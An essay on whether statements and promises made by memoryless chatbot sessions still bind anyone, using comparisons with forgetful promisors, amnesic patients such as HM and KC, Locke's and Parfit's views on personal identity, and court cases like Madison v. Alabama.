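# Amnesia, Spokespeople and Group Agents as Comparisons for the Commitments of Memoryless Chatbots

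## What is a commitment, and what does a chatbot session forget?

In philosophy of language, a commitment is an obligation that a person takes on by speaking and that others may hold her to. If she states a fact, she has to answer for its truth. If she makes a promise, she has to keep it. Either obligation can outlast the conversation by years, and the speaker ordinarily keeps track of it by remembering what she said. Chatbots built on large language models also produce statements and promises, but many of them keep no record of one conversation when the next begins. People have long dealt with similar cases. People with profound amnesia forget what they said an hour ago, institutions have to answer for what their spokespeople say, and companies and committees stay bound by their commitments while their members change.

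In an invented case, a customer opens the chat window on a retailer's website on Monday and asks how long she has to return a coat. The chatbot tells her that the shop accepts returns for 90 days, and when she explains that she has lost the receipt, it promises to flag her case for the returns desk. On Thursday she opens the window again to ask for a return label. The new session contains nothing from Monday. This time the chatbot tells her that she has 30 days, which is the retailer's published policy, and no flag appears on her order. She bought the coat five weeks ago, so she can get her money back only if the shop honors the 90-day answer.

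### What a statement commits the speaker to

In Monday's session, the chatbot made a statement about returns and promised to flag the case. The statement is harder to analyse, because "being committed to the truth" of something explains little until we say what the commitment involves. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili says it involves two responsibilities, which he calls accountability and discursive responsibility.

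Accountability means being open to criticism if one's claim turns out to be false. The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared asserting something to signing a contract, which exposes the signer to "the penalties of the social law" if the claim is false. These penalties are informal, in that other people may blame the speaker or stop relying on her word. The prospect of them gives speakers a reason to avoid false claims.

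Discursive responsibility is a speaker's duty to respond when someone questions the truth of a claim she has asserted, for example by asking "How do you know?" or "Is that true?" She can give reasons, point to the person whose word she relied on, or take the claim back, which cancels the duty. A speaker who only guesses that Luca kissed Mara doesn't have this duty, so she can dismiss the question "Do you really know that?"

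Marsili needs both accountability and discursive responsibility because a speaker can have one without the other. In one of his examples, a man at dinner "bets" that two absent colleagues are in bed together, though he knows they have more ordinary reasons for staying away. He is accountable, since he deserves criticism for spreading a falsehood, but he has no discursive responsibility to prove what he presented as a guess. A speaker in a debating exercise has discursive responsibility without accountability, because she has to defend a thesis that everyone knows she thinks false, and nobody may blame her for its falsity.

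On Thursday, the customer may complain about Monday's statement, which was false because the published policy is 30 days. Accountability requires someone or something that deserves the complaint and is actually harmed by losing trust, but it does not require the chatbot to do anything in response. The candidates include the session that ended on Monday, the model and the retailer. Marsili's definition describes what a speaker takes on, but does not settle who the speaker was in a case like this.

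Discursive responsibility requires more. Suppose the customer writes that the chatbot gave her 90 days on Monday, and asks which figure is true. Her question fairly challenges Monday's claim as well as Thursday's. Thursday's session can defend its own figure by pointing to the policy page, if the retailer has supplied it. For Monday's figure, the session has only the customer's word that the claim was made, and no trace of the grounds for it. It can easily generate the sentence "Sorry, that was a mistake". But a retraction cancels the retractor's own commitment, so the sentence retracts Monday's claim only if Thursday's speaker is Monday's speaker or has the standing to act for it.

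The same doubt applies to the contradiction between the answers. Marsili grants that an assertor arguably acquires a duty not to contradict herself later, though he leaves this duty out of his definition as superfluous. Answering 90 and then 30 is a reversal without notice if one speaker gave both answers, but only a disagreement if two speakers did.

The end of the session doesn't show that Monday's commitment lapsed. Marsili discusses several speakers who seem to escape the consequences of what they said. Galileo declared under coercion that the Sun goes round the Earth, and someone in the Middle Ages might have declared the same on the best evidence of the day. Neither deserves blame, all things considered, because each has an excuse, but an excuse makes sense only for someone who was already accountable. A prank caller on an isolated public phone has no excuse, but knows that nobody will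 trace him. On Marsili's view, he is liable de iure (by right) even if nobody can sanction him de facto (in practice). The same goes for anonymous internet comments, which the philosopher Peter Pagin had taken to carry hardly any commitment.

So the customer's inability to get Monday's session back does not by itself show that nobody is bound. But the parallel with the anonymous comment is limited, because a person wrote the comment and would face blame if her name came out. It is less obvious who would face blame for Monday's session, and philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can assert anything at all.

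### How a promise differs

The promise to flag the case works differently. J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, classed promising as a commissive, along with undertaking and declaring that one will do something. He put stating and affirming in another class, the expositives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*. Austin also thought that a liar is insincere in much the same way as someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it. Statements and promises differ in the direction in which words and world have to fit. A statement succeeds if the world is already as the words describe it, while a promise succeeds if the speaker later makes the world match.

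Pagin's test brings out a further difference between promising and asserting. If a speech act consists only of taking on obligations, a speaker should be able to perform it just by announcing that she takes them on. This works for promising, since "I hereby commit myself to flagging your case" is a promise, but it seems to fail for asserting. Someone who announces "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" has agreed to take the blame if Socrates did exist, but has arguably not claimed that he didn't. Marsili accepts the point with some reservations and adds to his definition of assertion the condition that the speaker must also present the proposition as true.

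The 90-day statement was false as soon as it appeared on the customer's screen. The promise was not yet broken on Monday evening, and failed only in the following days, when nobody flagged anything. A correction mostly repairs a false statement, at least if it arrives before anyone has relied on the claim, but the promise requires an entry in the retailer's order system. A speaker can also withdraw a statement on her own, whereas she needs the customer to release her from a promise. A promise therefore needs a memory or a note that lasts from the day it is made until the day it is carried out.

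The example is imperfect, because when a shop tells a customer its return period, it describes a policy but also comes close to promising to follow it.

### Why Monday is missing on Thursday

A session is one conversation with a chatbot. Its text is the only record of earlier replies available to the model, the trained network that produces them. The steps that follow when the customer presses return explain why Monday's text was missing on Thursday.

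A developer trains the model before any customer uses it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. The weights stay fixed during use, so nothing a customer types changes them. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, describes the working model as a fixed function from the preceding text to probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

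A model of this kind can follow even a short conversation only because the software around it resends the conversation at every turn. When the customer sends her fifth message, the retailer's software submits its standing instructions, the four earlier messages with their replies, and the new message, and the model computes its answer from all of this. OpenAI's guide for developers calls each such request "independent and stateless". Anthropic's guide describes the same arrangement for its Claude models and adds that a developer may write the earlier replies herself and submit them as if Claude had written them. So even on Monday, when the model produced its fifth reply, it had the promise from its third only as text in the transcript.

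The transcript has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation outgrows it, the earliest text drops out, whether or not it mattered, as Natangelo points out. A promise made near the start of a very long session can disappear before the session ends. Developers can enlarge the window, but the computation required grows faster than the window's length.

When the session ends, the model retains nothing from it. The retailer may well keep Monday's transcript in a log, but the log affects Thursday's reply only if the retailer's software includes it in the text sent to the model. "Forgetting" is a loose word for this, because the software sent different text on Thursday and no memory faded in between.

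Many chatbot products now retrieve some information from earlier sessions. Natangelo describes this kind of memory as mostly notes in outside storage, which the software puts back into the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats and saved memories, but it does not retain every detail, and temporary chats create no memories. Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in March, having previously limited it to subscribers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that memory is now on by default for individual plans and that a user can switch it off for a single chat. Google's Gemini builds a profile of the user from past chats if the user lets it save them, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what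 Google Gemini remembers about you*.

Memory is patchier in customer service. The service bot Fin has a memory feature in beta that keeps recent messages for 45 days and personal facts for 180, but according to Fin's help page, it doesn't cover anonymous visitors or the version of the bot for online shops. In May, The Letter Two's *Twilio Takes On ‘Agent Amnesia’ So Customers Never Have to Repeat Themselves* (2026) reported that the AI agents of Zendesk, a supplier of customer-service software, did not yet have built-in memory across interactions. A retailer's chatbot without memory is therefore not unusual, and the question about commitment arises in its simplest form in memoryless sessions. Memory would not obviously settle the question either. Anthropic's list of what Claude's memory contains is mostly about the user: her role, her projects and how she likes to communicate. A promise the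 chatbot made might be stored too, but the list doesn't specifically mention promises.

### Five questions to ask of any commitment

When a friend promises to return a book, the same person has the right to make the promise, owes the book, remembers the promise, brings the book back, and apologises if she fails. The customer has a problem on Thursday because these roles may belong to different parties, or to nobody. Five questions distinguish these roles.

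1. Who bears the commitment? The bearer is the person, group or thing that it binds. For the 90-day claim the candidates include Monday's session, the model behind all the sessions, the developer that trained it, and the retailer, which is the deployer: the company that put the chatbot before the public.

2. Who had the authority to undertake it? The retailer may have set up the chatbot to answer questions about returns without ever meaning it to extend the period or make arrangements for individual customers. She cannot see such limits from the chat window.

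3. Where is the record? It might lie in someone's head, in a log on the retailer's servers, or in a screenshot on the customer's phone. That a record exists does not mean that whoever has to answer can consult it.

4. Who can perform it? Flagging a case takes access to the order system. If the chatbot had none, only the retailer's staff could have kept Monday's promise, and nobody told them about it.

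5. Who answers for a breach? A tribunal in British Columbia faced a version of this question in February 2024, in a case that Natangelo recounts. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could book at once and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

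The three human cases differ in who bears the commitment and how it is remembered. A person with profound amnesia may be bound by a promise she doesn't remember, so any record of it is in a notebook or with other people. A press officer remembers what she said, but the institution bears the commitment and usually has to carry it out, and a dispute is likely to be about whether she had the authority to speak for it. In a company or a committee, the people who approved an undertaking may all have left by the time someone has to carry it out, so the group relies heavily on minutes and files where an individual would rely on memory.

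## Does a person who forgets a promise stay bound by it?

Most philosophers who write about promising assume that a promise can bind someone who has forgotten it. A serious argument against this view begins with John Locke, and it is easier to assess in a case of everyday forgetting than in a case of amnesia. Suppose Nadia promises in March to drive her friend Tom to the airport on the first of June, but by late May she has forgotten. On the ordinary view, she still owes him the drive and wrongs him if she doesn't turn up, and her forgetting affects only how much he should blame her.

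### How a promise ends

Nadia's promise ends if she drives Tom to the airport, or if he tells her not to bother. It can also end because circumstances defeat it. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, gives the example of a promise to go on holiday with someone. On his account, a promise excludes some considerations from the promisor's deliberation, so a conscientious promisor doesn't weigh a more attractive invitation against the promise. But if he is injured on the day of departure, seriously enough to justify staying at home, the promise no longer binds him and he wrongs nobody by staying. Owens also considers an injury that justifies staying at home only when combined with the better invitation. The promisor is then justified in breaking his promise, but he still wrongs the person he made it to.

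Forgetting differs from being injured. Someone who is hurt can give the injury as his reason for not going, but Nadia can't give "I'll have forgotten" as a reason for leaving Tom at home. She can only say afterwards that she forgot. Owens treats such explanations separately. Guilt and blame are normally appropriate when someone breaks a promise, but he notes that an excuse, such as severe depression, may qualify them. An excuse affects how Nadia and Tom should react to the breach, but it doesn't release her from the promise.

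Suppose Tom messages her on the last day of May to ask when she is coming. If forgetting had released her from the promise, he would only be asking for a lift, and she would be free to say no. On the ordinary view, she still owes him the lift, and she can't answer that the promise lapsed when she forgot it in April.

Philosophers disagree about where the obligation to keep a promise comes from. Liberman (2020) distinguishes theories that base it on a social practice, on the promisee's expectations, or on a "normative power", an ability to create obligations by declaring them. None of these theories makes it easy to argue that Nadia is no longer bound by her promise.

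The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held a view of the last kind. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), he says that a promise gives the promisee temporary authority over the promisor's will in one matter. Owens thinks that people often want this authority for its own sake. Besides any interest in predicting whether Nadia will drive him, Tom wants the right to decide whether she does. If her forgetting ended the promise, he would lose that right without agreeing to it or even finding out. Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, starts from the value that the power to promise has for the promisor. By binding themselves to others, people make cooperation and trust possible. But the power is worth much less if the obligation lasts only as long as the promisor remembers it, since Tom would have little reason to cancel his taxi if Nadia were bound to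 drive him only while she remembered.

*Promising* (Scanlon 1998) summarises the expectation theory as the idea that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Tom still expects his lift even if Nadia has forgotten her promise. The case is harder if both of them forget, because then nobody expects anything. T. M. Scanlon's own version of the theory, in *What We Owe to Each Other*, handles this case better than a simple one would. Under his principle, someone who has knowingly given this kind of assurance must do as she said unless the other person consents to her not doing it or she has some special justification. Forgetting isn't consent, so under this principle Nadia is still bound unless she has such a justification.

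Practice theories hold that someone who breaks a promise takes unfair advantage of the useful institution of promising, or damages it. On this view, whether forgetting releases a person depends on the institution's rules. A rule that released people who forget would be a poor one, because it would reward those who made no effort to remember and those who pretended to have forgotten.

Owens's account raises a difficulty for the ordinary view. He says one mark of an obligation is that it makes sense for someone to do a thing simply because she thinks she is obliged to do it. In late May Nadia doesn't think she is obliged, so the promise can't guide what she does. But it can guide her again as soon as Tom's message arrives, and she could have made sure of that herself by putting the date in her calendar. This answer assumes that a reminder would work, which is less certain for someone with profound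 amnesia.

### When forgetting excuses

In *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, Bernecker explains why forgetting might seem to be a complete excuse. On the standard account of moral responsibility, a person is responsible for what she does only if she controls it and is aware of what she is doing. Forgetting appears to fail both conditions, because people don't usually choose to forget, and someone who has forgotten a duty doesn't notice that she is neglecting it.

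Bernecker rejects this conclusion, partly because people have more control over their memories than the argument assumes. They can write notes, keep a calendar and get enough sleep. They can even make themselves forget to some extent. In one experiment he describes, researchers told some participants to forget the events of the previous week and others to remember them. Those told to forget later recalled about 24 percent fewer events. Someone who deliberately erases a memory, say by taking a pill, can't use the loss as an excuse.

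Often a person is to blame for forgetting because of an earlier choice. If Nadia knows in March that she is bad with dates and writes nothing down, her failure in June traces back to a choice she controlled and was aware of. Philosophers call this tracing. It doesn't cover every case, since according to Bernecker a person can seem blameworthy even when she did everything anyone could reasonably expect of her. He compares two explanations of such cases without choosing between them. Murray and Vargas argue in *Vigilance and Control* that many unwitting omissions are failures of vigilance.

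Psychologists have also found that people hold others responsible for some forgetting (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019, *Responsibility for forgetting*). These judgements varied with how much stress the forgetful person was under, but not with how much she cared about the thing she forgot to do. The studies compared a theory that bases responsibility on a person's capacities, which stress can impair, with one that bases it on what she values, and the results fit the first better. The researchers asked participants about fault, blame and guilt, because "responsible" can also mean merely that someone caused an outcome.

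*Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven experiments with 6,181 participants, who usually blamed a person more for a failure when the person put it down to forgetting. Participants tended to think that the failure could and should have been prevented, and the extra blame also affected their judgements about compensation. Forgetting reduced blame when the person had tried to remember, or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder.

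These experiments show that people don't ordinarily treat forgetting as a release from a promise. If Nadia's promise had lapsed in April, Tom would have nothing to blame her for in June. The experiments measure what people think about blame, though, and don't settle who deserves it.

### Locke's argument and Reid's reply

The strongest argument that the woman who forgot the promise is not bound by it is that she is not the person who made it. This argument does not depend on whether forgetting releases someone from a promise.

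Locke thought that consciousness is what makes someone the same person over time. She is the person who did a past action if her consciousness reaches back to it, whatever has happened to her body or soul since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that he also based moral responsibility on this relation. If he were punished for the actions of a self whose thoughts he could not remember, he asked, "what difference is there between that punishment, and being created miserable?"

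Locke was writing about punishment, but his argument extends to promises. A promise binds only the person who made it, and Nadia in June is that person only if she is conscious of having made it in March. She has forgotten making it, so on this argument it doesn't bind her. Tom has nothing to release her from, and she needs no excuse for not keeping it.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published the best-known objection to Locke's theory of personal identity in 1785. He imagined a brave officer who was flogged as a schoolboy for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy standard in his first campaign, and became a general late in life. When he captured the standard, he remembered the flogging. As a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. On Locke's theory, the young officer is the same person as the boy, and the general is the same person as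 the young officer. Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is identical to B and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C, so the general is the same person as the boy. But the general has no consciousness of the flogging, so Locke's theory also implies that he is not the same person as the boy, which is a contradiction.

Later philosophers repaired the theory by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories. The general remembers the officer's experiences, and the officer remembered the boy's, so all three are one person. But the argument about promises no longer works under the repaired theory. In June Nadia remembers much of May, in May she remembered much of April, and so on back to the day she made the promise. She is therefore the person who promised, even though she can't recall it.

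A defender of Locke could give up the claim about identity and say that responsibility depends on direct memory. Remembering isn't transitive, so Reid's contradiction doesn't arise. The general would be the same person as the boy but would not be responsible for robbing the orchard. But this view needs a new argument, because Locke excused the forgetful person on the ground that she was somebody else, and his defender now accepts that she is the same person.

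### Can a commitment weaken as a person changes?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a belief or character trait that persists. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Connectedness comes in degrees, so a woman of eighty may be continuous with herself at twenty but only weakly connected, since few direct links remain. Parfit argued that these relations are what matter, rather than identity as such.

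Parfit thought that desert might come in degrees because psychological connectedness does. In one example, a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at the age of twenty. Parfit suggested that the man may no longer deserve punishment. He also suggested that a promisor's commitment may weaken as they become less connected to the self who made the promise.

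The promisee may change too, but Parfit noticed that she can protect herself by asking for a promise that covers "you and all your later selves", just as anyone can accept a promise to help a third person. A promisor can't bind her own later selves so easily. If she says "I and all my later selves will help you", someone may object that she can commit only her present self, much as she can't commit her neighbours.

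In Parfit's best-known example, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates, and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to, and tells her to regard him as a different man if he loses his ideals. In middle age he does ask. She may feel that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man. A change in the person who received a promise could thus make it impossible to cancel, though a change in the person who made it might weaken it.

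This argument helps Nadia very little, because she has lost one memory in three months and thousands of other links connect her to the woman who promised. It also concerns psychological change in general rather than just forgetting. Someone who remembers every word of a vow, but whose beliefs and character have changed completely, would be less bound than an absent-minded person who has hardly changed. The argument matters most for promises made decades ago and for people whose psychology has changed profoundly.

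Advance directives are instructions that people write while competent about their later medical care. If someone with severe dementia is no longer the person who wrote the directive, it seems to have no more authority over her than a stranger's instructions would. But a theory that bases identity on psychological continuity has to specify how much continuity makes someone the same person. In a 1988 article on advance directives, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued for a low threshold, because contracts, promises, and civil and criminal liability all assume that people survive large psychological changes. If the threshold were high, a borrower might escape his debts through a religious conversion.

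This shows how much we would have to give up if we set the threshold high. It doesn't prove that the practices are right about identity. It also doesn't rule out part of Parfit's suggestion, since he could accept that the borrower is the same person and still say that the borrower is less strongly committed. Raz's account of promising gives a reason to resist that too. A thirty-year mortgage is useful to both borrower and lender because it holds through changes that neither can predict. If the obligation to repay weakened as the borrower's character changed, few lenders would offer one.

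The identity argument also applies to fewer people than it may seem to. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) discusses people with dementia who have lost values that once mattered to them. He sets aside the identity dispute, but notes that some of them keep so much of their memory and personality that it would be hard to deny they are the same people. Someone who has forgotten a single promise usually keeps far more of both.

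### Nietzsche on the ability to promise

In the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche asks how human beings became able to make promises. He treats forgetting as an active and healthy capacity that clears the mind for new experience. Promising requires an opposing capacity, which he calls a "memory of the will". A promisor has to remember her words and also keep willing what she promised until she does it, whatever happens in between. Nietzsche thinks societies created this kind of memory through pain, and he describes creditors who could injure a debtor's body as compensation for an unpaid debt.

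Nietzsche's claim is about what someone must be like to make promises, so it doesn't release Nadia, even though by late May she no longer wills anything about the airport. When she made her promise, she could keep an intention for three months, as most adults can, and forgetting this one doesn't show otherwise. His account of punishment even assumes that people stay bound by what they forget, since creditors would otherwise have no claim on a debtor who forgot his debts. If anything, his claim raises a doubt about whether people who can't keep any intention for long can make certain promises in the first place, which is a different question from whether forgetting releases them later.

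### Forgotten statements

Suppose Nadia also texted Tom in March that parking at the airport is free for the first hour. She was wrong, and when he drives himself there in April, he gets a fine. By then she has forgotten the message.

Nadia's accountability, in Marsili's sense, doesn't depend on her memory. She made a false claim, and Tom may criticise her for it or trust her less next time. Her forgetting doesn't excuse the claim either. Forgetting can excuse a broken promise because it explains the breach, but if Nadia was at fault for what she said about parking, she was at fault when she said it, before she had forgotten anything. Bernecker similarly distinguishes harm that someone causes by forgetting from a past wrong that she has since forgotten. In the second case, he says, memory loss that wasn't the person's fault may still mitigate her responsibility. He doesn't say how, and it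 is hard to see what it would mitigate here. If Nadia had a good excuse, such as an out-of-date sign at the airport, she already had it in March, before she forgot.

Someone who has forgotten making a claim needs outside help to meet her discursive responsibility, the duty to defend the claim or withdraw it. If Tom asks Nadia "How did you know that?" about a message she has forgotten, she can't answer until she finds out which claim he means. She hasn't yet failed in her duty, because it requires a response only when someone challenges her, and she hasn't understood the challenge. Once Tom shows her the message, she can defend the claim or take it back. Saying "I don't remember writing that" does neither. It might be a reason to check whether the message is genuine, but if it is, she is still responsible for the claim.

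The message shows Nadia what she said, but not necessarily why. Bernecker explains that other memories sometimes block a memory that is still stored, and the right cue can then bring it back, but a memory that has decayed is gone for good. So the message may remind Nadia of the sign she had read. If it doesn't, she can look for fresh evidence or withdraw the claim, although Tom's fine would still have to be paid if she withdrew it.

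A person who forgets a claim hasn't withdrawn it. Franklin-Hall's discussion of dementia suggests a parallel. He describes Ms. Bell, who used to care about keeping heirlooms in the family and now happily gives them to neighbours. If she can no longer understand what she used to value and why, he argues, she hasn't revised that value, and it is still hers, as her last real judgment on the matter. He is writing about what is good for her, not what she owes anyone, but retraction seems to work in a similar way. Nadia retracts her claim about parking only if she considers it and rejects it. If she tells Tom in May that drivers pay from the first minute, with no memory of having said otherwise, she has contradicted herself without taking anything back, and Tom can fairly ask which statement she stands by.

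### How the law treats lost memory

The law of contract mostly agrees with the ordinary view. In the United States and other common-law countries, courts ask whether a person had the mental capacity to make a contract when she made it. If a woman signs a contract to sell her house and then develops dementia, the buyer can still enforce it, and a guardian may have to complete the sale for her. Later incapacity matters in two situations. An unaccepted offer generally lapses if the person who made it loses capacity. A contract that only one particular person can carry out, such as a commission to paint a portrait, ends if illness makes her unable to do it, even if she remembers the commission.

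This is limited evidence about morality, because contract law also has to protect buyers and lenders, who can't monitor the health of everyone they deal with. But it does support Buchanan's observation that contracts presuppose a person who survives great psychological change.

Criminal law challenges Locke's argument more strongly. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Madison v. Alabama* (2019) concerned Vernon Madison, who killed a police officer in 1985 and was sentenced to death. He later had several strokes, and doctors diagnosed vascular dementia. He said he could no longer remember the killing. The Court had already held that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids a state to execute a prisoner whose mental illness prevents him from rationally understanding why the state wants to execute him. Madison's lawyers asked whether the ban also forbids executing someone who can't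 remember his crime.

The Court held that memory loss alone is not enough to prevent an execution. "Moral values do not exempt the simply forgetful from punishment," Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the eight justices who took part. She said the test is whether a prisoner understands the reasons for his punishment, not whether he remembers the crime. People can understand the Civil War without having lived through it. Someone who has forgotten her first day at school can still understand what happened when her mother tells her that the teachers sent her home for hitting a classmate.

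Locke knew that courts punished people for acts they didn't remember, such as crimes committed while drunk. His explanation was that courts can't reliably tell real memory loss from pretence. He thought that on the Day of Judgment, when all secrets are known, nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of. Locke's explanation doesn't fit Kagan's reasoning, because she concluded that the state may execute a prisoner whose amnesia is genuine and whose mind is otherwise sound.

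The decision is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody argued Locke's side. By oral argument, Madison's lawyers had conceded that memory loss alone did not bar execution. The three dissenting justices complained that the lawyers had switched to a question they had not asked the Court to hear, which was whether dementia, like delusions, could make a prisoner unfit for execution. The majority held that dementia could. Because the majority couldn't tell whether the Alabama court had understood this, it set aside that court's judgment and sent the case back without deciding whether Madison was fit to be executed. The ruling also concerns only whether a criminal sentence can be carried out, not whether a promise still binds.

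Even so, the Court set a limit that also matters for promises and statements. Memory loss can count in a prisoner's favour if, together with other impairments, it stops him from understanding why the state is punishing him. The Court's example is a person who has difficulty keeping any memories and so quickly forgets even what people have just told him about the crime and the punishment. Hearing the story from her mother helps the woman in the school example because she can remember it afterwards. Someone who forgot it within minutes would need to hear it again each time the subject came up.

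## What can people with profound amnesia still undertake?

Some people do forget within minutes what others tell them, like the prisoner in the Supreme Court's example. If the ordinary view is right, promises they made before their illness or injury can still bind them. It is harder to say whether they can make new ones, because someone who promises on Monday to phone on Friday usually relies on memory to keep the promise. Research on three patients, known as HM, KC and DB, gives some idea of how much a person can still decide and plan without memory for events.

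### Three patients

In 1953 a surgeon treating HM's epilepsy removed tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. HM was 27, and for the rest of his life he had severe anterograde amnesia, the inability to form such memories. He could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. He could still learn skills, though. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had tried it before.

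KC injured his brain in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. He lost all of his episodic memory, so he could not recall experiencing any event from before or after the accident. He kept his semantic memory, or knowledge of facts, from before the accident but had trouble learning new facts afterwards. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) report in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* that he knew when he was born, that he had visited New Orleans during college and that his brother had died.

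DB lost his episodic memory after a cardiac arrest cut off the oxygen to his brain. According to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, his impairment was as severe as KC's, and neither man could picture his own future. DB could still talk sensibly about the future in general.

### Does agency require episodic memory?

Writers have often described people with profound amnesia as trapped in the present. *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015) quotes the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who described one of his patients as "isolated in a single moment of being". A stronger claim is that nobody can be a self, or an agent who acts over time, without episodic memory. The philosopher Carl Craver, who studied KC, argues against this claim. He warns that accepting it would also mean denying that people like KC can take on commitments. KC's promises would then bind him no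 more than a small child's would, however well he understood them.

The idea that KC was stuck in the present comes largely from an interview with the psychologist Endel Tulving. When Tulving asked KC what he would be doing the next day, KC was silent for 15 seconds and then said he didn't know. Asked to describe his state of mind, he said, "Blank, I guess," and compared it to looking for a chair in an empty room.

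Craver and colleagues think people have read too much into this exchange. In a later interview, the psychologist Shayna Rosenbaum asked KC about time. He said that the future is events that haven't happened yet, and that he could change it "by doing different things". He also knew that a murderer can't undo the murder. When the researchers asked him to place 15 events from his life on a timeline, he put ten in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about. But he placed events too close to the present, and he usually thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

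The researchers also tested KC's attitudes and choices, because he might have learned to talk about time without caring about it, much as people born blind can talk competently about colours. On a standard questionnaire, he scored in the lowest one percent on living for present pleasure, and only slightly higher on the fatalistic view that nothing he did would matter. His highest scores were for a positive view of his past and an orientation towards the future.

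A delay-discounting task measured how much KC valued money he would have to wait for. In such tasks, people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. The sum they would accept now in place of, say, $100 in a year shows what the delayed $100 is worth to them, and repeating the question for different delays produces a curve. *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) reports that KC valued money less when he had to wait for it, which he should not have done if time meant nothing to him. His curve did not fall much more steeply than other people's, though it should have if he lived only in the present. Craver and colleagues plot his curves for $100 and $2,000 over delays of up to ten years, and both fall well within the range of 18 control participants.

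Kwan tested several other people with amnesia from different causes and found that, like KC, they gave normal weight to future rewards and risk. Most became more willing to wait when reminded of a coming event in their own lives, as healthy people do, although they could describe the event only poorly. Other researchers found no such effect in a similar test.

KC also had a settled character. Before the accident he worked as a roadie for rock bands, drank and sometimes behaved rashly. Afterwards he was calm, quiet and content. When Tulving asked him to describe his own personality, he described the man he had become rather than the one he used to be. He had somehow learned this about himself, though he could not recall ever behaving calmly.

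In a much older case, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked a woman with amnesia as they shook hands. The next time he offered his hand, she pulled hers back, though she didn't remember the pin. When he pressed her for a reason, she could say only that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. The experience had changed how she behaved towards him, but she could not justify her suspicion by saying what he had done.

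### How far the evidence goes

If KC could take the future into account without any episodic memory, then episodic memory isn't necessary for doing so, even if other patients can't. But KC kept a great deal of semantic knowledge and may have relied heavily on it, so his results don't extend to people who have lost that knowledge as well.

The discounting task also left out most of what makes a promise hard to keep. Each question showed KC both sums and the delay, and he had nothing further to do once he had chosen. In the Iowa Gambling Task, by contrast, players draw cards from several decks and have to learn from their wins and losses which decks pay best. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that people with hippocampal damage never came to prefer the better decks, even with no delay between cards. Someone with such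 damage might make a sensible decision about a promise when another person explains it, but never learn from experience that they tend to break their promises.

All three men had more trouble imagining a particular future than reasoning about the future in general. In 1992 someone asked HM what he would do the next day, and he replied, "whatever is beneficial". That is a reasonable policy, but a friend couldn't tell from it whether he would be at the station at noon.

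KC's grasp of regret was similarly general. He could define it, and he said that a person who regrets something might "try to make it right", but he could not name any regret of his own. He was as prone as other people to the Allais paradox, in which people favour a certain prize more strongly than standard decision theory allows. They may do so because they expect to regret gambling and losing when they could have had the prize for sure, so Craver and colleagues take the result as some evidence that KC was sensitive to future regret. The evidence is indirect, because people may simply give extra weight to certainty. In any case, KC could regret breaking a particular promise only if someone told him he had broken it.

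### Is the man who promised still there on Friday?

Craver also answers the argument that KC can't be bound because he doesn't last as one person. Locke tied identity to consciousness of one's past, but many later philosophers require only the right causal links between earlier and later mental states. Craver argues that if such links are enough, KC had plenty of them without episodic memory. HM's skill at mirror drawing on the third day came from his practice on the first two. A mood can outlast the memory of its cause, and a calm temperament carries over from one week to the next.

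Causal links alone can't be enough, because they also run between different people. A teacher's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia causes her pupil to believe it, but the pupil doesn't become the teacher. Philosophers who hold this kind of view therefore require the links to arise in the right way, for example through the continued working of one brain. KC easily meets that condition. But the accident changed his personality as well as his memory, and on Parfit's view that might weaken promises he made before it, as a young roadie. The change doesn't affect promises he made after the accident, when his character was stable.

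So if KC promised on Monday to phone a friend on Friday, there would still be someone on Friday whom the promise could bind. Whether he could validly make the promise on Monday is a separate question.

### Consent without memory

Researchers faced a similar question whenever they asked KC to take part in a study. In *Consent without memory*, Craver and Rosenbaum (2018) ask whether someone with episodic amnesia can consent to an experiment. They also ask what episodic memory contributes to the ability to consent, if anything. Cases of amnesia can show this because some patients still have normal intelligence, factual knowledge and short-term memory.

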